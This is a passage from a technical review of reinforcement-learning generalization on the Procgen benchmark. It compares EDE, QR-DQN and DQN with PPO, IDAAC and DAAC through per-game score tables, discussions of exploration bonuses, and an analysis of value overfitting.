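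The example also has some bearing on goals. As Jiang and colleagues point out, "moving up" and "avoiding the big fish" look the same at the start of the training level. An agent that has run into the big fish from every direction has learned something closer to avoiding it. Exploration can separate two possible aims if they require different actions somewhere in the training levels. It can't do this in standard CoinRun levels. The researchers measured only returns, so they didn't test whether better exploration changes which goal an agent learns.

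### How EDE explores

Counting visits doesn't work in Procgen because the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen in two different levels. Jiang and colleagues built an agent called EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), which instead estimates how unfamiliar a situation is from how much several predictions disagree.

EDE starts from QR-DQN and predicts 200 quantiles of the return for each of the 15 actions. The return falls below a correctly predicted 10% quantile one time in ten. The first part of the network turns the screen into 2,048 features. Five sets of final layers, called heads, each predict the quantiles from those features. The heads start with different random weights and train on different batches of stored play. Their predictions should become similar for situations the agent has met often and stay different for those it has rarely met.

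Write $\theta_{ij}$ for the value that head $i$ gives to quantile $j$ of some action in some state, with $M$ heads and $N$ quantiles. Let $\bar\theta_j$ be the average over the heads, and let $Q$ be the average of all $\bar\theta_j$. EDE computes two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\right)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\bar\theta_j - Q\right)^2.$$

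Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between heads about the same quantile. It comes from a lack of experience, so more play can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of returns that the heads predict on average. In Procgen, much of it comes from uncertainty about which level the agent is in, and more play can't remove that.

Suppose there are only two heads and two quantiles. The first head predicts 2 and 8, and the second predicts 4 and 10. The averages for the two quantiles are 3 and 9, and $Q$ is 6. Each prediction is 1 away from the average for its quantile, so the epistemic variance is 1. The two averages are each 3 away from 6, so the aleatoric variance is 9. Both heads predict a wide spread of returns for this action, but their predictions are close to each other, so there is little to gain from trying the action again just to learn more.

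When it collects experience, EDE takes the action with the highest sum of value and bonus,

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)\right],$$

with $\varphi$ equal to 30. If going left has a value of 6.0 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.01, it scores 6.3. Going right, with a value of 5.8 and an uncertainty of 0.02, scores 6.4, so the agent goes right. As it learns more about that action, the bonus should shrink and the choice revert to whichever action has the higher value.

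The bonus alone still leaves a problem. Once the agent plays well, it stops visiting the situations that good play avoids, and the network may forget what it knew about them. EDE therefore gives each of the $K = 64$ copies of the game that supply its experience a different bonus weight. Copy $k$ uses

$$\varphi\,\lambda^{\,1 + \frac{k}{K-1}\alpha},$$

with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 7$. If the copies are numbered from 0, the weights run from 18 for the first copy down to about 0.5 for the last. Some copies go on exploring throughout training while others play almost greedily, and all of them feed the same replay memory. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalized exploration.

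Each head also learns from its own batch of 512 remembered steps, so one update uses 2,560 steps, compared with 512 in QR-DQN. If all five heads adjusted the shared part of the network, that part would learn much faster than the heads, so EDE lets only one randomly chosen head adjust it at each update. In a small test of a three-head version, with one run on each of seven games, letting every head adjust the shared part lowered the scores. The extra heads mean that EDE takes about 2.5 times as long as QR-DQN.

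### What EDE gained

Jiang and colleagues tested EDE with five runs per game under Procgen's easy protocol, which the earlier comparison of Rainbow and PPO did not use. EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high.

The comparison with policy-gradient agents is less clear. Jiang and colleagues compared EDE with PPO and IDAAC, a PPO-based agent with separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) had reported the best test scores on Procgen with IDAAC in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Jiang and colleagues, who include Raileanu, report that EDE beat both agents on the median and the interquartile mean but was about level with IDAAC on the mean.

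The scores in their own appendix don't bear this out. It gives raw test scores for each game, which can be rescaled with Procgen's standard constants and averaged over the 16 games:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| EDE | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |

By these numbers, EDE is well behind IDAAC on both measures and only slightly ahead of PPO on the mean. Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. The IDAAC scores in the appendix come from the earlier paper, which tuned the settings for individual games, whereas Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE on BigFish alone. They also reran rival agents with published code for some comparisons, and those runs may have scored lower. None of this affects the improvement over QR-DQN, but it makes the claim that a value-based agent had caught up with the best policy-gradient agents look doubtful. EDE's scores also vary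 widely between games, with strong results on some and scores near or below zero on others.

### Which parts of EDE mattered

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers tested parts of EDE separately and compared them with other ways of exploring. Adding just the uncertainty bonus to QR-DQN helped. Just varying the amount of exploration between copies of the game did less well than the bonus, and EDE, which combines the two, did best.

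QR-DQN had significantly lower training and test scores when its exploration bonus included aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty. An agent with that bonus favors any action with unpredictable results, even if it can never learn to predict them. Bootstrapped DQN and DQN with UCB, which use several copies of ordinary DQN's value estimate to guide exploration, did worse than plain DQN on Procgen, although both are competitive on Atari. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the same failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since ordinary DQN doesn't predict a distribution that could be used to tell them apart. Another possible explanation for DQN with UCB is that it used the bonus weight of 30 chosen for EDE, which may be far too large for a different measure of uncertainty.

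Of the other methods, the learned noise that Rainbow uses did best, though still worse than EDE. Repeating a random action for several steps improved QR-DQN only slightly. This method explores farther than $\epsilon$-greedy, but it doesn't take into account what the agent already knows. The baseline's share of random actions fell to about 11% within the first tenth of training and stayed close to 10% after that, far below the 90% that worked best in the grid.

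These experiments suggest that EDE's exploration helps, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from exploration alone. EDE also averages five predictions, which can make value estimates more accurate, and uses five times as much remembered play in each update. The reported ablations don't include a QR-DQN agent with the same five heads and ordinary random exploration, which would isolate the effect of EDE's exploration. The comparison between the two types of bonus comes closest, because it changes only how the agent explores. It shows that one bonus works better than the other, but not how much the better one improves on having no bonus.

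### Crafter

Jiang and colleagues also tried EDE on Crafter, an open-world survival game that generates a new world for every episode. The score combines an agent's success at many different tasks into a percentage. After a million steps, the averages over ten runs were:

| Agent | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| LSTM-SPCNN | 12.1 |
| EDE | 11.7 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 4.6 |
| Rainbow | 4.3 |

DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and uses it to train its policy. LSTM-SPCNN has a specialized network with about 100 times as many weights as EDE's.

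EDE scored almost three times as high as Rainbow, the agent the researchers built it from. They write that they changed only the exploration, but according to the appendix, they also replaced Rainbow's predicted distribution with QR-DQN's quantiles, doubled the batch size and removed prioritized replay. This version of EDE also explores differently from the Procgen version, which spreads its exploration over 64 copies of the game. It runs only one copy, so it draws a random value for each action from a range that widens with epistemic uncertainty and takes the action with the highest draw.

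Crafter has practically unlimited worlds, so its scores don't measure transfer from a limited set. PPO and Rainbow scored almost the same, so there is also no gap between policy-gradient and value-based agents for exploration to explain. However, Rainbow scored far below what a value-based agent can achieve on Crafter.

### Does poor exploration explain the gap with PPO?

A change could improve QR-DQN without fixing what made it worse than PPO, so Jiang and colleagues ran two experiments to rule out other causes.

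One possibility was that DQN learns each level more slowly than PPO, so that its shortfalls add up over 200 levels. When both agents were trained on a single level from each game, however, their averages did not differ significantly, and DQN usually learned slightly faster. This suggests that DQN's trouble comes from having to learn many levels at once, which fits the difficulty that Cobbe and colleagues had with Rainbow on varied levels. But the averages cover only the ten games on which both agents scored above 0.5, which excludes any game where DQN couldn't learn even a single level. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the six missing games, where a basic learning problem would have shown up.

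Jiang and colleagues also tested whether DQN suffers from not knowing which level it is in. PPO learns more from the rewards it received, while DQN relies on its own predictions of future reward from the next screen, which are hard to get right if the same screen can mean different things in different levels. They gave DQN the number of the current level as an extra input, so in principle it could have learned each level separately and done as well as it did on single levels. Its training scores did not improve, and they conclude that not knowing the level is probably not the main problem in training.

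That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The network received the level's number only in its final layers, after it had processed the image. The number was encoded as a list of 64 numbers that had no meaning to the network until it had learned what to do with each of the 200 levels. The failure could mean that the information was useless, or that the network didn't learn to use it. The second explanation would suggest that the network was hard to optimize, which better exploration may or may not fix.

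Exploration may help by teaching the agent about situations that matter only on new levels, as in the grid, or simply by helping it learn its training levels better. Jiang and colleagues accept that both could be true. They compared training and test scores for seven existing algorithms and found a strong positive correlation on many games. Where the correlation was positive, an extra point in training came with almost an extra point in testing, so faster learning alone could account for higher test scores on those games. However, all seven algorithms were based on PPO, and the researchers expect the relationship to be different for value-based agents.

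Jiang and colleagues conclude that effective exploration is "a key factor" in improving the training and test performance of value-based agents. The results for EDE support this, but not the stronger claim that value-based agents lag behind PPO because they explore poorly. PPO's own exploration is simple, since it samples from its policy with a bonus for spread-out probabilities. If poor exploration were holding back DQN in particular, EDE's kind of bonus should help DQN more than PPO. Jiang and colleagues suggest that similar ideas could also improve policy-gradient agents, but they didn't test this. If PPO gained just as much, exploration would matter for generalization in both families but explain little of the difference between them.

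The remaining candidate explanation in the analysis is value overfitting, where a network predicts returns by recognizing individual levels. Predicting a distribution of returns should reduce this overfitting, and QR-DQN did beat DQN, but EDE improved on QR-DQN by more than QR-DQN improved on DQN.

### Changes to the network

Later work on the DQN family has changed other parts of the agent. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) modifies the bootstrapped update and uses the protocol with 200 training levels. Two other papers change the network and report the effect on Procgen scores.

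Clark and colleagues added six more improvements to Rainbow and called the resulting agent Beyond the Rainbow (BTR). The additions include a deeper image-processing network known as Impala, limits on how strongly each layer can amplify its input, and a more flexible way of predicting distributions. On 60 Atari games, BTR's interquartile mean was 7.4, on a scale where 1 is human performance, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow. The Impala network contributed the most. On Procgen, BTR beat a Rainbow agent that already had a wider version of the same network, and it took 8 hours to train instead of 41. Cobbe and colleagues had trained that Rainbow agent on unlimited levels, so the comparison probably reflects how well the agents learn Procgen more than how well they transfer to new levels. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that BTR doesn't match the best agents on Procgen, including PPG, the extension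 of PPO that did well in the 2020 competition.

Measurements on the Atari game Phoenix show how easily a greedy choice can change. In BTR, the values of the two best actions differed by 0.282 on average, and a single update to the weights changed the preferred action in 3.8% of states. Without Munchausen, an added part of BTR that changes the training target, the difference shrank to 0.055 and the preferred action changed in 11.0% of states. When values are that close, a small prediction error on an unfamiliar screen can make a value-based agent choose the wrong action. But Phoenix has no held-out levels, so whether larger gaps between values help agents on new Procgen levels is an open question.

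A change that helps both families is less useful for explaining the gap between them. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) reports such a change, which alters one step in the Impala network. In the double-width version, the image-processing layers output 64 maps, each an 8-by-8 grid of numbers showing where in the image the network has detected some feature. The usual design passes all 4,096 numbers to the next layer, while Impoola passes only the average of each map, 64 numbers in total. This shrinks the next layer from about 73% of the network's weights to 4%, and the whole network from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million.

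Averaging keeps how much of each feature is present but discards most information about where it is. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the fish in BigFish by a few pixels, PPO's action probabilities changed a lot with the original network and much less with Impoola. The benefit was largest in games where the camera doesn't follow the player, so the same situation can appear anywhere on the screen. Across all 16 games, the largest Impoola network they tested raised PPO's interquartile mean score on new levels by 17% over the original design, with 35% fewer weights. DQN also improved on both training and new levels.

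Other changes have so far worked in only one of the two families. Trumpp and colleagues gave PPO two techniques that other researchers had developed for value-based agents. One gradually removes small weights during training, and the other restarts parts of the network that have stopped responding. Neither raised PPO's scores. The team suspects this is because the techniques were designed for value-based agents, and adds that its runs of 25 million steps may have been too short to show a benefit.

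In these experiments, DQN remained substantially below PPO on new levels with either network. This is one of the more even comparisons available, because both agents had the same image-processing network, the same 200 training levels and a search over the same five learning rates. But it doesn't show the best that value-based agents can do. Trumpp and colleagues extended DQN with double Q-learning, multi-step targets and a simplified form of prioritized replay, but not with predicted distributions or EDE's exploration, which had brought the clearest gains on Procgen. DQN also did best with the lowest of the five learning rates, so an even lower one might have worked better.

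## Failure to learn or failure to transfer: the scores game by game

We need training and test scores for each game to tell whether an agent failed to learn its training levels or failed to transfer what it learned. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues give both for EDE (their version of QR-DQN with an exploration bonus), PPO, and six agents built on PPO, all trained under Procgen's easy protocol.

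The table lists the raw scores of EDE and PPO and the generalization gap calculated from them. The last column shows the score of the policy trained with masked observations.

| Game | EDE training | EDE test | EDE gap | PPO training | PPO test | PPO gap | Masked policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 27.5 | 22.1 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| StarPilot | 46.9 | 49.6 | −2.7 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
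| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| BossFight | 10.6 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| CaveFlyer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Leaper | 9.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Climber | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Jumper | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Ninja | 9.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Plunder | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
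| Heist | 7.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| FruitBot | 27.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 28.8 | 26.2 | 2.6 | −1.5 |
| CoinRun | 6.6 | 6.7 | −0.1 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Chaser | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

EDE has a higher training score than PPO in 11 games and a higher test score in eight. The gap between its training and test scores is larger than PPO's in seven games, smaller in seven and the same in two. By this measure, the value-based agent doesn't transfer worse in every game.

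### Games where EDE's lead carries over

EDE scored higher than PPO on both training and new levels in BigFish, StarPilot, Dodgeball, BossFight, CaveFlyer and Leaper. It led by 18.3 points in training and 18.4 on new levels in BigFish, and by 2.6 points on both in BossFight. In StarPilot, EDE did better on new levels than on its training levels. This may be chance, since its scores on new levels had a standard deviation of 2.4 between runs.

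The most striking case is Dodgeball, where PPO's score fell from 5.3 in training to 1.6 on new levels. That is almost exactly the masked policy's score, so hardly anything PPO had learned carried over. The other policy-gradient agents also transferred poorly, and none of the six agents built on PPO scored above 4.2 on new levels. EDE, the value-based agent, transferred well in this game, scoring 15.9 in training and 13.3 on new levels.

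### Games where EDE fails to learn

In Miner, EDE scored less than the masked policy even on its training levels, while PPO scored 11.7. EDE's gap between training and test scores is much smaller than PPO's (0.4 against 3.3), but only because EDE learned so little in training. The contrast is milder in Chaser, where PPO also did poorly.

In CoinRun, EDE reached the coin in about two thirds of both training and new levels, compared with half for the masked policy. Because EDE missed the coin in about a third of ordinary levels, it is poorly suited to a test of which goal it has learned.

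In Maze, EDE learned little in training, scoring 5.7 compared with the masked policy's 5. PPO learned its training levels well but scored only 5.5 on new ones, so it mostly failed to transfer.

Jiang and colleagues point out that value-based agents in general, including EDE, do much worse than policy-gradient agents in Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner. They suggest that these games require generalization with long-horizon planning. But in three of the four, EDE did badly even on its training levels, so it had trouble with those games before it had to generalize.

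EDE used a discount factor of 0.99 and PPO used 0.999, so EDE gave less weight to distant rewards, which could make long tasks harder for it. However, EDE matched PPO on the training levels of Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open doors before it gets any reward. EDE did worst compared with PPO on Miner, which gives rewards along the way. The discount factor therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but measuring its effect would require running EDE with 0.999.

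### Games where EDE learns but doesn't transfer

In Climber, EDE scored 3.1 points more than PPO in training but only 0.1 more on new levels. Jumper, Ninja and Plunder show the same pattern, with training leads of 0.7, 1.8 and 2.1 points and almost equal test scores. Whatever EDE learned beyond what PPO learned apparently helped only on the training levels.

This happens with policy-gradient agents too. PPG and IDAAC, two extensions of PPO, both scored 10.2 on Climber's training levels, about the same as EDE. On new levels, PPG scored 2.8, EDE 5.7 and IDAAC 8.3. The 200 training levels clearly contain enough information to play new ones well, and some PPO-based agents use it much better than others.

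Heist looks like the clearest failure of transfer. EDE and PPO did equally well in training, but on new levels EDE fell to 1.5 and PPO to 2.5. Both scored below the masked policy, which can't see but scored 3.5, and none of the PPO-based agents scored above 3.5. Heist therefore doesn't show that PPO transfers where EDE fails. Scoring below the masked policy suggests that what the agents learned hurt their play on new levels, perhaps by sending them down routes that had worked in some training level.

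FruitBot fits none of these patterns, because the two agents are close in both training and testing.

### Learning and transfer on average

Averages over the games show how much each problem contributes overall. On Procgen's normalized scale, where 0 is the masked policy, the scores in the appendix give:

| Agent | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| PPG | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
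| EDE | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

EDE scored slightly higher than PPO in both training and testing, and the gap between its training and test scores was nearly the same as PPO's. It trailed IDAAC, the best PPO-based agent here, by only 0.05 in training but by more than three times as much on new levels, so most of the difference between them comes from transfer. PPG had the largest gap of the four agents but still the second-best test score, because it learned so much in training.

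The type of game matters more for the gap than the choice between EDE and PPO. Kopping (2022), in *Performance Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for the ProGen Benchmark*, sorts the games by when they give rewards. CoinRun, Heist, Jumper, Leaper, Maze and Ninja reward the agent only for completing the level, while the other ten also give rewards along the way. Applying this division to the scores of EDE and PPO gives:

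| Rewards | Agent | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | EDE | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Only at the end | PPO | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Also along the way | EDE | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Also along the way | PPO | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Both agents' scores dropped about three times as much on new levels in games that give a reward only at the end as in the other games. Part of this comes from the scale, on which 0 is the masked policy's score. That policy already completes many levels of these games, so the range from 0 to 1 covers fewer levels, and failing a few more lowers the score more. The scale can't explain why EDE is ahead of PPO in one group of games and behind in the other, but each group has so few games that a couple of unusual ones could produce that difference.

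### How the choice of average changes the ranking

The agents' ranking can change depending on how we combine their test scores. The next table adds UCB-DrAC, a PPO-based agent that learns to respond the same way to altered versions of a screen. The interquartile mean averages an agent's middle eight game scores. The standard method pools individual runs instead of averaging each game first, so published values can differ a little. The last column divides an agent's raw score in each game by PPO's and averages the results, as *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* does.

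| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Average relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 176% |
| PPG | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 150% |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 136% |
| EDE | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 175% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 100% |

UCB-DrAC is ahead of EDE on the mean and the median but behind it on the interquartile mean. EDE's lead over PPO also grows from 0.03 on the mean to about 0.1 on the interquartile mean. This is because the interquartile mean excludes EDE's four worst games, Maze, Heist, Miner and Plunder. Excluding extreme results makes sense when they are accidents, but EDE's failures in Maze and Miner are among the main results to explain when comparing the two families.

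Averaging relative to PPO has the opposite problem, because a few games can dominate. EDE scored 8.3 times as much as PPO in Dodgeball and 6 times as much in BigFish, mainly because PPO scored so little there. In the other 14 games, EDE averaged 98% of PPO's score. Yet on this measure EDE is level with IDAAC, which is well ahead of it on the other three. (*Decoupling Value and Policy* reports 164% for IDAAC, somewhat less than its scores for the individual games imply.)

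Counting wins avoids the problem of scale but treats tiny differences like large ones. EDE and PPO each have the higher test score in eight games. In Climber, Jumper, Ninja, Plunder and FruitBot, however, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. PPO's scores in Leaper also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Without these six games, each agent has five fairly clear wins.

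Even these wins come from comparing scores across separate experiments. The PPO scores are identical to those in *Decoupling Value and Policy*, including the standard deviations, so they come from that paper's runs and code. That paper reports ten runs per game, while Jiang and colleagues report five for all agents.

Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish. Without that game, the mean test scores of EDE and PPO are almost equal, at 0.326 and 0.324. IDAAC's lead probably isn't due to the game-by-game tuning that Jiang and colleagues say it received, because the IDAAC paper describes choosing one overall combination of settings for its reported results.

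### Do better training scores bring better test scores?

The link that Jiang and colleagues found between training and test scores, across PPO and the six agents built on it, varies a lot from game to game. They measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranking of the seven agents by training score with their ranking by test score. If $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ agents without ties, the correlation is

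$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $r_s$, is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In BigFish, four agents have the same rank in both rankings, and the other three move by one, two and three places. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so $r_s$ is 1 − 84/336 = 0.75.

The scores in the appendix give a positive correlation in ten games and a negative one in six. It is highest in BossFight and Leaper, at 0.89, and lowest in Maze, at −0.44. Miner, Heist, FruitBot, Ninja and Dodgeball also have negative correlations, several of them close to zero. According to Jiang and colleagues, most of the games with negative correlations are either nearly solved or too hard for current agents to make much progress on. In FruitBot, for instance, all seven agents scored between 26.2 and 28.6 on new levels, so their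 ranking depends on small differences.

Seven agents are also so few that a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only five games reach that. A single unusual agent can change the result. Prioritized level replay (PLR) chooses training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them, and its reported training scores are often far below its test scores (2.6 and 27.9 in StarPilot). Leaving PLR out changes the correlation in Ninja from −0.07 to 0.55.

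Jiang and colleagues expect a different pattern among value-based agents, and EDE's scores give this some support. In Leaper, where the correlation is among the highest, EDE outscored IDAAC in training (9.0 to 8.3) but scored lower on new levels (6.4 to 7.7). In Plunder, EDE scored higher than PPO in training but slightly lower on new levels. But in BigFish and BossFight, EDE kept its full training lead over PPO on new levels. Testing whether training success predicts test success among value-based agents would require both scores from several such agents in each game.

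### An independent comparison

Kopping's master's thesis compares DQN and PPO directly on all 16 games. She trained PPO, REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method without a critic) and two separate implementations of DQN, all with the same network design. Training used 200 levels and 3 million steps on the easy setting, which is 12% of the steps in the standard protocol, and 500 levels and 12 million steps on the hard setting, which is 6%. Each result is an average over three runs.

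PPO had the highest training scores in every game except Plunder, where REINFORCE did about as well. On the easy setting, PPO reached the masked policy's score in training in every game, while one DQN implementation reached it only in FruitBot and the other only in BigFish, Chaser and FruitBot. Kopping gave DQN the same discount of 0.999 as PPO, so a shorter horizon can't explain DQN's poor results here, although the short training might.

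The thesis nevertheless concludes that REINFORCE and one of the DQN implementations "generalize best", because their gaps were around zero or even negative. As in EDE's Miner result, the gaps were small mostly because these agents had learned so little. Kopping notes that PPO still scored higher on new levels and that a fair assessment has to consider both the gap and the score on new levels. She suggests that the negative gaps may have arisen because agents learned to solve a few kinds of level that happened to be more common in testing. With three runs and such low scores, they could also be noise.

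The two DQN implementations used identical settings, but in CaveFlyer, Climber and CoinRun, one improved during training while the other got worse. This makes it risky to compare scores from different papers, as the table of EDE and PPO scores does. The tuning was also uneven, because Kopping used PPO settings that Procgen's designers had tuned for the suite but tuned DQN herself on four games, adjusting one setting at a time.

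REINFORCE ran with PPO's settings and no separate tuning. It learns a policy rather than action values, but much like DQN, it rarely reached even the masked policy's score. So learning a policy instead of action values can't alone explain PPO's advantage in this comparison.

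## Value overfitting: why a separate policy may be protected

The best action can be the same in two levels even when one takes much longer to finish. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus use this to argue that an agent needs more information to predict returns accurately than to act well, and that much of the extra information applies only to one level. If they are right, relying on that information can make an agent that acts on its value estimates transfer badly to new levels, a problem that an agent with a separate policy can avoid.

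One example comes from Ninja, where the player earns 10 for reaching a goal that always lies to the right. Two levels open with the player, the bombs and the platform in the same places, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. Moving right is best in both. A PPO agent finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so the opening screen of the black level has the higher true value. The goal is still out of view, and nothing the player can interact with shows how far away it is. A network can still predict both returns correctly by linking black with a high value and blue with a low one. This value overfitting works on the training levels but fails on new ones, where background color has nothing to do with level length.

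### A worked example

Suppose a coin worth 10 lies to the right of the player, 20 steps away in a short level and 100 steps away in a long one. With a discount of 0.99, going right is worth $10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.18$ in the short level and $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.66$ in the long one. Stepping left and coming back wastes two steps, which multiplies the value by $0.99^2$.

| | Go right | Step left first | Cost of the detour |
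|---|---|---|---|
| Short level | 8.18 | 8.02 | 0.16 |
| Long level | 3.66 | 3.59 | 0.07 |
| Difference between levels | 4.52 | 4.43 | 0.09 |

The difference in value between the levels is about 28 times the value lost by taking the detour in the short level and 62 times the value lost in the long one. Because training reduces squared error, a network lowers its error far more by distinguishing the levels than by distinguishing the actions. If it predicts the average value of going right, 5.92, in both levels, its squared error is about 5.1. If it distinguishes the short level but predicts the same value for both actions there, its squared error is less than 0.01.

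A greedy agent depends on that small difference between actions. Suppose that on a new short level it underestimates the value of going right by only 0.1 and overestimates the value of going left by the same amount. It then rates right at 8.08 and left at 8.12, so it steps left. One such mistake lowers the return by 0.16, but an agent that repeats it every time it sees the same screen never gets the coin.

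A higher discount factor doesn't help much. With the 0.999 that Raileanu and Fergus used on Procgen, going right is worth 9.80 in the short level and 9.05 in the long one. The detour lowers the value by about 0.02, which is still less than 3% of the difference between the levels.

However, even a large error can be harmless. If the network mistakes the short level for the long one, its estimates are 3.66 and 3.59. Both are more than 4 points too low, but the agent still moves right. The level's length mainly affects the state's value, which is part of every action's value, and has much less effect on the differences in advantage between actions. An error that shifts all the estimates equally doesn't change the greedy choice. Value overfitting therefore hurts a greedy agent only if the errors differ between actions, or if learning to recognize levels damages the features the network needs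 to compare actions.

DQN seems likely to make uneven errors across actions, because each remembered step corrects only the estimate for the action the agent took. If the agent nearly always goes right in a blue level, training links blue with a low value for going right. The estimate for going left gets few corrections and may stay too high. During training, the agent can correct this mistake by going left and learning from the result, but it no longer learns on a new blue level, so the mistake remains.

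Some value-based designs may limit value overfitting. Rainbow's network computes the state's value and the advantages in separate branches, so the value branch can store the memorized length of a level, where it affects all actions equally. But both branches use the same image features. QR-DQN, which did better than DQN on Procgen, can predict a wide range of returns for a screen that might belong to either a short or a long level.

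### Signs that critics memorize levels

Raileanu and Fergus looked for value overfitting in PPO agents whose actor and critic share most of a network. They trained agents on 200 to 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but had larger errors in their value predictions at the end of training. Raileanu and Fergus take this as evidence that accurate value predictions rely on features that don't transfer.

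But the number of levels could produce this pattern by itself. A larger set is harder to memorize, which raises the value error, and the agent also learns more about the game from it, which raises the test score. The results fit the idea that critics memorize small sets of levels, but they don't show that this memorization is what hurts the policy.

Predictions within a single level give clearer evidence of memorization. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly from start to finish, as the true value does. Predicting this requires information about how many steps remain, even when the goal is out of view. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, predictions for the opening screens of 200 training levels also generally differed less from level to level when the agent had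 trained on more levels.

Raileanu and Fergus also tested the effect of changing only the background. They collected 1,000 screens from 20 training levels and made ten copies of each with different backgrounds. The features and value predictions of PPO and PPG changed more across backgrounds than the features and advantage predictions of the two agents that Raileanu and Fergus had designed to avoid value overfitting. But the amount by which action probabilities changed did not differ significantly between agents. They note that this measure is imperfect because some actions have the same effect. In Ninja, for instance, two actions move the player right. The experiment shows that irrelevant backgrounds affect a critic's predictions, but it doesn't establish how much this affects behavior.

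### Replacing values with advantages: DAAC and IDAAC

An obvious remedy is to give the policy and the critic separate networks. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues tried this with PPO on Procgen in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) and found that sharing a network was critical to good performance. Raileanu and Fergus point out that a policy's own training signal is noisy, while learning to predict values gives the image-processing layers a steadier one. A policy with its own network loses that steadier signal.

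Their first agent, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), offers a substitute. Its policy network learns to predict the advantage of each action it takes, while a separate network predicts values and supplies the advantage estimates. The policy network maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a L_A,$$

where $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S_\pi$ is a bonus for spread-out probabilities, and $L_A$ is the squared error of the advantage predictions. In the worked example, the value of going right differs by 4.52 between the two levels, but the cost of the detour differs by only 0.09. A network that predicts advantages therefore has much less to gain from recognizing the level.

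IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant") adds another network, called a discriminator. It receives the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first screen came earlier. The policy network, in turn, learns to reduce

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D),$$

which is smallest when $D$ is 0.5 and the discriminator is only guessing. Features that show how much of the level remains would give away the order of the screens, so this training discourages them.

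Raileanu and Fergus report that DAAC's average test score was 162% of PPO's, compared with 164% for IDAAC and 152% for PPG. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is well within the variation between runs, so the discriminator seems to add little on average. In training, PPG scored higher than both, at 145% compared with 131% for DAAC and 132% for IDAAC. DAAC therefore did worse than PPG on the training levels but better on new ones, as we would expect if its features transfer better.

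To find out which parts of DAAC mattered, the researchers tested two variants. One kept the separate value network but made the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network to predict both. DAAC did better than both variants in most games and about as well in CaveFlyer and Maze. The first variant differs from DAAC only in what the policy network predicts, so its lower test scores suggest that predicting values harms the policy's features, at least compared with predicting advantages.

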